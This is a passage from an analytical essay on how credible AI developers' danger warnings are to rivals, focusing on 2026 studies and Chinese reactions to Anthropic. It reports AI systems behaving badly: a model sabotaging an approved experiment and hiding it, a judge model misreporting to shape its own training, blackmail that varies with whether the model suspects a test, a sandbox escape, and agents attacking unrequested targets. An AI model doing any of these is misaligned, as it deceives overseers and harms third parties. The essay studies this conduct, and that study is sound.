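These replies defend the study as research, but they are less help to a leader trying to persuade a rival. A counterexample is a good reason for the leader to retrain its own model. To ask a competitor to stop work, the leader needs to show that the behaviour is likely, and Summerfield and colleagues think the evidence cannot show that. They also reject the idea that catastrophic stakes justify a lower standard of proof, because work that isn't credible damages the whole field.

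Researchers have since begun to distinguish what models can do from what they tend to do. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests whether models scheme of their own accord and whether they can scheme when given guidance. GPT-4o invents the output of the software used in the tests, which is presented to the tested models as real.

Sacks's point about real-world cases has also become harder to defend. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer to pressure him into accepting its code. The July attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, but its target was a real company.

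### What the 2026 studies add

A rival that reran the original blackmail test on the newest Claude models would probably see no blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, which the company credits to changes in its training. Evidence of this kind can therefore go out of date before a rival checks it.

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in 14 models from six developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They invented scenarios, ran them with an automated auditing tool, read the transcripts and kept the compelling scenarios, which they then ran 20 times per model. In one, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference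 in 11. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models tested hid nothing in a combined 200 runs.

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the rate. By the method Lynch and colleagues used for their error bars, 11 cases out of 20 are consistent with a true rate of about 34 to 74 percent, and none out of 20 is consistent with a true rate as high as 16 percent. They also warn against ranking the models, because they had refined the scenario against a few of them, and a model that never misbehaved in this version might do so in another.

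The transcripts are public, which answers the suspicion that the researchers picked the worst runs of a scenario. They say, though, that they deliberately looked for scenarios in which models would fail. These scenarios resemble actual jobs more than the blackmail story did, but they are still simulations, so the rates of misbehavior do not show how often the same models misbehave for paying customers.

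Lynch and colleagues also found that a model scoring another model's behaviour can distort the evidence without any human intending it. Researchers often use models this way, as Anthropic did in 2025. Lynch and colleagues gave various models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that a "no" would help train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6 percent of 90 attempts. When the prompt said that a "yes" would have that effect, it was wrong in 16.7 percent.

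The refusals concerned mass surveillance and distress in AI systems, and Claude models often take a moral position on these subjects. Models from other companies made far fewer errors. The high error rates may therefore not extend to other subjects. A rival still has good reason to score the leader's transcripts itself, which takes few resources.

### When a model notices the test

Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of it inside all six models it examined. The researchers trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from the kind users send. Given one prompt of each type, the best classifier for each model would identify the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

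Models' ability to recognize when they are being tested seems to grow with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured this ability in 15 models of up to 70 billion weights and found a regular increase with size across four model families. If the trend continues in larger systems, the leader's strongest models will be the hardest to test.

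Summerfield and colleagues doubt that such findings show awareness, since a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Their objection is weaker when models behave differently in the runs they judge to be tests. According to VentureBeat, Claude blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it thought it was in a test.

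Claude blackmailed far more often in runs where it treated the scenario as real, so a later model that always suspected a test could score far better without having improved. Anthropic's perfect scores might reflect better training, better recognition of a famous test, or both. But the runs were grouped by Claude's own judgment, and whatever led it to treat a scenario as real might also have led it to blackmail. Lynch and colleagues found no such gap in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which hid its interference in 7 of the 12 runs where it said it might be in a test and in 4 of the other 8. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

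Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, lets a hostile reader explain away any result. A model that misbehaves may have recognised the scenario as fiction and played the villain, and one that behaves well may have done so because it recognised the test. Alarming and clean results are therefore both weaker evidence, with likelihood ratios closer to 1, and a leader can't reassure anyone with a clean result.

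Records from real use avoid much of this problem, but usually only the company that runs the system has them, and outsiders can't rerun the events. This makes these records the easiest evidence to dismiss as invented, even though they best answer doubts about realism.

### A leader whose AI argues too well

A leading developer with very capable AI may be harder to believe because its systems could fabricate the evidence and write the argument for it. A strong model can presumably produce thousands of plausible transcripts with matching logs, and a more capable model would leave fewer mistakes for a rival's analysts to catch. So the more a rival believes the developer's claims about its AI's abilities, the less it should trust a transcript it cannot check.

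*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI argues, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they had been talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

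The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.6 points further than laypeople selected through a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching against the AI that had beaten them, and the AI still won by 4.1 points. Professional canvassers did no better in a third experiment. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

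The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

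A rival that knows this should pay little attention to how convincing the leader's case feels, since a false case might feel nearly as convincing. But it should give as much weight as before to a test it runs itself.

The experiments show much less about governments. The participants were paid volunteers, alone in a chat with a stranger whose motives they had no special reason to doubt. A ministry knows who sent the warning, can take weeks over it and can have specialists check each claim. Knowledge helped a little even in the experiments, where the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed. The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again 5 to 10 months later. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a technological race.

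Many participants who disagreed with the position at first were still persuaded. After talking to the AI, 48 percent of them agreed, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans. But the experiments didn't test distrust of whoever is making the argument, which is different from disagreement with the position. A cautious government could still ask for a short case with few claims, the format that removed the AI's advantage, and insist on a way to check each claim.

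### What each kind of evidence can rule out

The table below compares six kinds of evidence. Query access means the rival sends its own requests to the leader's model. A reproducible recipe is the prompts, code and settings the rival needs to run the test on its own model.

A rival that holds the model's weights can look for hidden instructions and run any test it likes, but if the leader trained the model to misbehave, the model will also misbehave in the rival's tests. A recipe that reproduces the behaviour in the rival's own model removes that doubt and gives away far less, but it fails when the behaviour appears only in the leader's strongest system. None of the six is enough by itself to show whether a result carries over to real use.

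| Evidence | Suspicions it removes | Suspicions it leaves | What it reveals to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written report | None, though it commits the leader to figures that others may later disprove | All of them | The finding, and what the leader tests for |
| Transcripts | Picking among runs, if the leader announced the runs in advance and publishes them all | Invention, a rigged model, a slanted scenario | Prompts, tools and some of the model's reasoning |
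| Live demonstration | Invention, if the rival chooses the time and some of the inputs | A rigged model, a rehearsed scenario | That the ability exists, and perhaps how the model uses it |
| Query access | Invention and picking, since the rival designs the tests | Hidden instructions, training to misbehave | Answers that the rival can use for distillation |
| Weights | Invention, picking and hidden instructions | Training to misbehave, unless the leader also opens its training records | The whole model, which the rival can run and strip of safeguards |
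| Reproducible recipe | Invention and a rigged model, if it works on the rival's own system | A slanted scenario, though the rival can read and change it | The method, which for a capability claim may be a working attack |

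## How has China read American warnings in 2026?

Three of Anthropic's warnings drew a large response in China in 2026. The April warning was about a single model, the June warning about AI that builds its own successors, and the September warning about the pace of the whole industry. Chinese ministries, state newspapers, university researchers and people who work with AI responded differently, and some of the harshest critics accepted much of what Anthropic said.

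Chinese officials already explained American AI policy as an attempt to contain China. In May 2025 Washington warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend AI chips might be breaking US export rules, and China's commerce ministry replied that the United States was abusing export controls "to contain and suppress China". *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (Bishop, 2025) reports this reply and translates an article by a research institute affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence agency. The article was about an American decision to scrap a rule on chip exports and sell large numbers of chips to the Middle East, which its title called the start of a new era of "AI containment" of China. If the institute saw containment even in a partial loosening of the rules, an American request that China slow down was unlikely to be received more favorably.

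### April: a model held back

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. It said that Mythos had found and repaired a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, an open-source library for handling audio and video, and had escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and leaked information to the internet. Anthropic then set up Project Glasswing, in which companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase use a limited version of Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in software. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, counted about 40 participating organisations at first and about 150 by June, including NATO. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated a range of Chinese reactions to the announcement in *Claude Mythos*.

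Chinese readers had reasons to distrust Anthropic. Amodei has long supported export controls and warned about dictatorships armed with AI. Anthropic doesn't officially offer Claude in China, where some people call it the "anti-China AI". Even so, ChinaTalk found the Chinese technology press slightly grudging but respectful, and few writers loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about the model.

This may be because Chinese programmers had a basis for judging the claim that did not depend on Anthropic's honesty. Any competent programmer can look up a repaired flaw in public code, and many in China already used Claude's coding tool and knew what earlier models could do. An anonymous security researcher interviewed by the consumer technology outlet X.PIN still added the condition "if everything" in Anthropic's technical account was true.

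Commentators argued about Anthropic's motives. GeekPark, a publication for technology entrepreneurs, ran a defence of the company by a pseudonymous author, who reasoned that it had to publicise the threat to get anyone to prepare for it, but could not release the capability without risking a chain of attacks. The author said nobody yet knew whether this judgement was right, and noted that Anthropic had accidentally leaked more than 500,000 lines of its own code in late March.

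Founder Park, GeekPark's outlet for company founders, was much more suspicious. It wrote that selling access to models makes money, but "collecting protection money makes money too". It imagined Amodei announcing that evil nations were six months to a year from having the same ability, and that Mythos would protect upright companies that shared Anthropic's values. In this imagined announcement, how soon each company was protected would depend on how much it paid and how it scored on values.

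The satire led to a serious business worry. For three years, weaker developers had assumed that the best models would always be on sale. If a leader stops selling its best model, weaker developers can't distil it, and they may struggle even to learn how it solves problems. ChinaTalk notes that Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose business is selling access to models, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January.

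The influencer account Cyber Zen Heart thought that Anthropic's concern for safety was partly genuine, and that announcing a model "too strong to make public" also helped the company set a higher price and control who could buy. Once Glasswing's participants had used up $100 million in free credits, Anthropic planned to charge them $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million that it produced, well above the price of its previous best model.

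If that is right, the decision to withhold Mythos is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. It is a costly signal only to the extent that Anthropic lost sales, and the company still sold access to some customers at a higher price. Anthropic probably gave up some revenue, because a general release would have brought in many more customers, but an outsider can't calculate how much.

### Evidence of danger as a display of strength

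Cyber Zen Heart also observed that Anthropic was refusing to let people use its strongest model while telling them exactly how strong it was. Whatever its intentions, any developer that proves its system can do damage also shows how strong that system is.

China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC argued that Chinese systems would stay exposed for longer because China was outside the programme. Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices run much of the same open-source software and many of the same operating systems in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Glasswing's members could learn about the flaws quickly and repair them, while Chinese security companies, without access to the model or the findings, would have to look for the same weaknesses themselves. The analysts expected the gap in security technology to widen.

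Their complaint is weaker for open-source software, because Chinese users can also install the repairs that maintainers publish, and the Linux Foundation, a major home of open-source projects, belongs to Glasswing. It is stronger for the time between discovery and repair, and for software that no member of the programme maintains. In those cases, Chinese users who believed Anthropic's evidence learned that their systems had vulnerabilities but not where, which was unpleasant and not very useful.

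Evidence that a system can do harm gives a rival a reason to fear it and a reason to want a similar one. Which reason is stronger depends largely on where the danger comes from. If the system's owner could use it to attack others, a rival is safer with a comparable system of its own, but if the system may escape its owner's control, a rival that builds one puts itself at risk.

Anthropic's announcement contained evidence of both dangers. The flaws Mythos found show what an owner could do with it, and its escape from the sandbox suggests that the owner may not be fully in control. None of the passages ChinaTalk translated discusses the escape. The security researcher expected Mythos to make attacks easy for unskilled people, and thought it made sense to let big companies test their own defences first. IDC's analysts focused on competition between countries and concluded that Chinese companies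 could rely only on themselves. They also regretted China's shortage of specialists and the strain of paying for its own research. A Chinese official could easily take that as a reason to spend more on AI.

Such commentary shows how a race might speed up, though it isn't evidence that one did. A handful of translated articles may also not reflect what Chinese engineers thought of the escape. But if these articles are at all typical, Anthropic's most persuasive evidence in April was also the least likely to make a rival slow down.

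### June: a pause with conditions

Anthropic's report *When AI Builds Itself*, published on 4 June, was about loss of control. The analysts at Fudan University's centre for AI governance summarised its argument. Anthropic warned that within two years AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors, with people gradually dropping out of the work. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*. As evidence, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into the company's own software in May, up from single digits before early 2025. It also cited a finding by METR, which measures AI abilities, that the length of the tasks leading models can finish in half of their attempts was doubling about every four months.

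Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together, under the same conditions and with ways to check on one another. It said that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less. In the sentence the Fudan analysts quote, Anthropic asked only that the world be able to slow or temporarily stop work on the most advanced AI if it chose to, which is milder than the call for a pause they describe.

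The analysts gave several reasons to doubt Anthropic's motives, beginning with the report's timing. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, and on 1 June it confidentially filed to go public. The report appeared three days later. Anthropic's reputation for safety sets it apart from its competitors, and the analysts wrote that strengthening it just before a share sale would be commercially understandable. They added that figures showing how fast Claude was improving could both alarm governments and impress investors.

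The timing fits their explanation, but by their own account Anthropic publishes warnings often. They list its regular reports on the misuse of Claude, the Mythos announcement in April, co-founder Jack Clark's forecast in May that self-improving AI was about 60 percent likely by the end of 2028, and the June report. A company that issues warnings this often will have one close to almost any date that matters to it. The three-day gap is therefore weak evidence of why Anthropic wrote the report, although the share sale may well have affected when it came out.

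They also pointed out that Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter asking all laboratories to pause for six months, and that he took up the idea only when his company had reached its highest valuation. In September he wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Either a belief that the danger was growing as models improved or his company's rising value over the same years could explain why he changed his mind.

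The analysts' point about American security agencies is harder to answer. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude became the first leading model approved for the US government's classified networks. The day after the June report, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. To a Chinese reader, the company asking everyone to slow down for safety was also helping a hostile agency prepare attacks.

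Anthropic had in fact been penalised for holding to some of its principles. It refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February the president told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence secretary labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said in court that this would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The Fudan analysts treated the dispute as another part of the company's "safety narrative".

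Losses on that scale are good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about those two uses. But the limit on surveillance protects Americans, and neither limit prevents Claude from being used in cyber operations against other countries. The losses also have little to do with whether AI will soon build its own successors, so Beijing could accept that Anthropic has principles and still learn nothing about the danger it was warning of.

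The analysts complained that Anthropic offered only a vague willingness to join a pause, with no clear commitment to slow its own work to the same extent. Five days after the report, Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A sincere company might behave like this, since it would expect a lone pause to hand the lead to someone more reckless. But an insincere company could safely make the same conditional offer, because it would not expect the others to agree. The offer by itself is therefore very weak evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere.

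The lack of verification is the analysts' best argument because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a company can train a model out of sight in a private data centre, and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. Anthropic had conceded that checking an AI agreement would be harder than checking a nuclear one. AI has no agreed standards or independent inspectors, and more of the work is moving into secret settings. In May the Defense Department announced that eight companies would supply AI for its classified networks. The analysts added that models now change within weeks or months, so several generations might pass while diplomats negotiated a pause.

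They went too far in arguing that a pause would have to cover thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source projects. They themselves described Anthropic's proposal as concerning well-resourced frontier laboratories, of which there are far fewer. The rest of their argument applies to Chinese laboratories as much as to American ones, so it would give an American official the same reasons to doubt a Chinese promise.

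Much of the analysts' doubt about the danger itself came from Western sources. They relied on the American researcher Gary Marcus and on Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, for the view that Anthropic had exaggerated how close self-improving AI was. They also cited the presidential adviser David Sacks for the claim that Anthropic wanted to protect its position. They themselves mostly concluded that a pause was impractical and that Anthropic had mixed interests.

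On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers and has since released successors to each. The company, which had spent months describing its models' unusual powers, protested that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what worried the government. The government had responded to evidence of danger by reserving the technology for Americans. The Fudan analysts suggested, drily, that President Trump and his commerce secretary might have read Anthropic's proposal closely and decided to act before it was too late.

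### September: pacing the frontier

The third warning came on 12 September, in Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said two things had convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and in the July attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

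Amodei used *pacing* to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm it. He did not ask for a halt. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability. He proposed three steps but did not insist on strict order. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying what the others did.

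He also wrote that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In the same essay he said that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, although global pacing would require China's cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted stronger protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

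Chinese readers paid most attention to what Anthropic's CEO expected his AI curbs on China to achieve. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a People's Daily Online reprint of an article from the state-run Global Times, quotes his belief that they would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

### How Beijing answered

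The foreign ministry gave the mildest official response. At a press conference on 14 September, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all sides should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press report on ABC News, 2026). Guo objected to the tone and effect of the warning but did not claim that the technology was safe.

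The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan, who was quoting Global Times. She said the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. The Associated Press quoted the ministry only on a related dispute. A few days earlier, three US security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. The ministry called the accusation groundless, said many AI companies used distillation, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Chinese developers were already facing American accusations when Amodei asked for tougher action against them.

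Global Times was much harsher than the foreign ministry. In an editorial on 13 September, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" disguised as a rational statement about safety. It said the ban on chips and equipment, the campaign against distillation and the protection of model weights were parts of a hidden agenda. It accused Amodei of wanting to strangle China's development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards, as ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) recounts. The tone is abusive, but the order of events it describes is fairly close to Amodei's plan, since he hoped to widen the American lead and also wanted an agreement with China.

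The specialists Global Times interviewed gave fuller reasons. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking China to cooperate while trying to hold it back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance pointed to free Chinese models that threaten Anthropic on cost and performance.

Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, described how AI companies can profit from fear. Once people believe that AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, he said, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business, which raises its value and keeps out new competitors. But he also said that the long-term risks deserved serious attention.

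Three days later, the newspaper extended the argument to American critics of a slowdown. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, experts said that technology executives who wanted to slow down and politicians who refused to were both trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that anyone who is ahead and finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no company would actually slow down.

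Ma may turn out to be right, but his newspaper's theory has a weakness. If American calls to slow down and American calls to carry on are both taken as signs of a plan to contain China, neither is much evidence for the plan. The experts could reply, correctly, that both sides named China as their reason. That is evidence that Americans of many kinds want to stay ahead, which Amodei had said openly, but it doesn't show that he made up the danger.

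Some Western critics saw the same proposal as a favour to Beijing. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump that "whoever wins AI wins". According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. His dismissal also weakened the warning abroad, because a Chinese official deciding whether to believe Amodei could see that Trump, whose agencies had every chance to examine the evidence, did not act as though he believed it.

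### Does the chip demand discredit the warning?

Global Times inferred from Amodei's wish to hold China back that his concern about safety was a disguise. But he may both want to hold China back and believe in the danger. His request for chip controls is strong evidence of a disguise only if someone who did not believe in the danger would be much more likely to ask for them than someone who did.

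Amodei's record suggests that he would have asked for chip controls whether or not his warning was sincere. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to some American models at lower cost, he defended export controls as a way to keep democracies at the forefront of AI, 20 months before he called for a slowdown. If a sincere Amodei would demand chip controls 90 percent of the time and an insincere one 95 percent, the demand reduces the odds that he is sincere by only about 5 percent.

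His change of mind about slowing down is harder to interpret. In an earlier essay he had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he thought a slowdown was necessary. The attack on Hugging Face and the speed of recent progress could explain this. But Chinese models had also improved by then, and Qi's article cites a Stanford report in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7 percent. A rival could reasonably suspect that the narrowing gap influenced him too.

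Anthropic has a coherent case for combining a slowdown with chip controls, because a leader needs to be far ahead to stop and fix a problem without being overtaken. Anthropic set out this case in two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens the controls, stops distillation and establishes a commanding lead. In the other, Chinese developers stay close behind and the two sides run a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" race.

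Suppose American developers are six months ahead of China's and both countries progress at the same speed. Over three years, the Americans could delay their work by six months before China caught up. If chip controls slowed Chinese progress by a quarter, China would make 27 months' progress in those three years instead of 36. The Americans could then delay by 15 months, which is within the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

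Someone sincerely afraid of losing control of AI might therefore want chip controls. Slowing China would also directly reduce the number of dangerous systems.

For Beijing, however, this calculation is worrying. The Americans could use their 15 months for safety research, or they could keep going at full speed and end up 15 months ahead. China would have to trust them to choose safety research, without having agreed to any part of the arrangement. Patell and Guest describe this difficulty, in which a state about to pull far ahead cannot easily make a credible promise to behave well afterwards. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put Beijing's side to the Associated Press. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

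Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticizes the essay's argument about China but accepts much of its starting point, including that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He thinks that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and doesn't explain how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. He also sees a contradiction in assuming that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

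Chinese officials can learn little from the demand for chip controls about whether Amodei believes his warning, but they can learn a good deal about what China could expect if it acted on the warning. An official has good reason to refuse the request even if he thinks Amodei is completely honest.

An offer to exchange some access to chips for a verified slowdown would have been much better evidence of sincerity, because a company that only wanted to hold China back would never make it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still wanted coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and applauded the White House for agreeing on a hotline with China for AI incidents. The evaluators are some evidence of sincerity, since they make it harder for the company to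 say one thing and do another, but they do not make the chip controls more attractive to Beijing.

### Chinese warnings about AI

People in China could reject Amodei's essay and still think AI is dangerous. The Associated Press reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for China to speed up building a system for managing AI security risks. On 13 September, the same day as the Global Times editorial, a top security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. KPBS reported that Chinese leaders have also warned about foreign organisations with advanced AI.

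Most of these official warnings concern what other countries might do with AI. The Mythos announcement made that danger vivid, and a government that worries about it will probably want stronger AI of its own. Global Times came closer to Amodei's main fear in its editorial attacking him. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the editorial said shutting China out would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". Global Times evidently expected its readers to take loss of control seriously enough for the argument to work.

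*China's AI Strategy*, a 2025 essay by Di, likens America's pursuit of superhuman AI to a quest for divine enlightenment and expects the American AI bubble to burst. Di prefers China's emphasis on practical uses, and he would probably see a forecast that AI will soon build its own successors as part of the same faith. But he expects even ordinary AI to harm employment, and foresees deeper inequality and social conflict. A leading developer hoping to persuade him would do better to begin with evidence about unemployment than with evidence that AI could escape human control.

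Chinese warnings also serve Chinese interests. Global Times mentioned the loss of control to argue against excluding China's companies. Xi Jinping has called for a framework for governing AI among developing countries while presenting China as a pioneer of open-source AI, the approach in which Chinese companies compete best. An American who asked who gains from these statements and when, as the Fudan analysts did with Anthropic's, would find plenty of reasons for suspicion. This method can reveal motives, which nearly everyone who speaks about AI has, but it can't show whether the danger is real. To judge that, either side would need evidence it could check itself.

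## Why do rival companies call warnings marketing, and have any changed their minds?

American researchers had been calling American AI companies' warnings self-serving since 2019, starting with OpenAI's, before Beijing made the same accusation.

### GPT-2, the first model held back

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, announced GPT-2, a program that predicts the next word in a text and could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI (2019) released a small version but withheld the full model, its training code and its data, because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the announcement.

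Many AI researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold its full model was a stunt. The Next Web recounts Yann LeCun's joke that every new human might spread fake news too, so perhaps people should stop making babies. IEEE Spectrum quotes another researcher, Zachary Lipton, who found the technology unremarkable. A better complaint was that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists but not to academics. EFF, an American digital-rights group, also objected that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, with no serious assessment, and had stopped anyone else from making one.

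OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, and by August it knew of five other groups that had reproduced the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. It published the full version in November. Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing the more capable GPT-3, often in ways it had not worried about much, such as advertising dubious medical products.

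A rival counting AI companies' false alarms would probably include OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, though OpenAI had claimed rather little. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and later explained that it was worried about text generators in general more than about this one. The headlines about an AI too dangerous to release went much further. People who worked on policy reacted better than researchers did. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they appreciated that somebody had begun to set norms while the stakes were low. OpenAI did not open its API, the service through which developers use its models, until June 2020, so it can't have lost many sales by withholding GPT-2. The decision was therefore weak evidence of danger, though a desire for attention explains it better than a desire for revenue.

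### The charges against Anthropic

Seven years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same accusation against Anthropic. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, he told a podcaster that this was "clearly incredible marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to building a bomb, announcing that you are about to drop it on someone's head, and offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. The Chinese satire about protection money had made a similar joke.

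Altman's complaint was mostly about access. He suggested that some people in technology use safety as a reason to limit AI to a few people, and said that OpenAI would lean towards wider release. Because he was talking about a direct competitor's best product, his remark deserves the same skepticism he showed towards Anthropic's.

David Sacks, the presidential adviser who dismissed the blackmail study, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* reports that LeCun has made similar arguments. Regulation could plausibly have that effect. A mandatory safety test costs small and large companies roughly the same, so it burdens small ones more, and restrictions on open-weight models would hurt the developers who publish them without affecting Anthropic's closed models. Amodei has asked for mandatory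 testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, though Axios' *AI's manifesto war* notes that he stopped short of supporting a blanket ban on open weights.

But a company that sincerely feared its own technology would also ask for rules, so the request is weak evidence for either explanation. Anthropic has also suffered from the alarm it raised. The government's order in June took its two best models off the market for several weeks, and no competitor lost as much.

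Gary Marcus thinks OpenAI's and Anthropic's talk of a slowdown is "pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public that has turned against AI. OpenAI, like Anthropic, had announced a preliminary filing for a share sale in early June. Stop AI activists, who want much stronger action, call the same commitments empty words.

The technical objections are easier to test. Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos was a modest step. An earlier Anthropic model had already found more than 500 unknown flaws, and Mythos scored 83.1 percent on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with that model's 66.6 percent. Newport drew on a round-up by Marcus, in which one security researcher noted that an attack on the Firefox browser worked only with common protections switched off. The chief executive of Hugging Face reported that small, cheap models had recovered much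 of Mythos's analysis when shown the same flaws. All eight models tested by the security expert Stanislav Fort found a bug that Anthropic had advertised.

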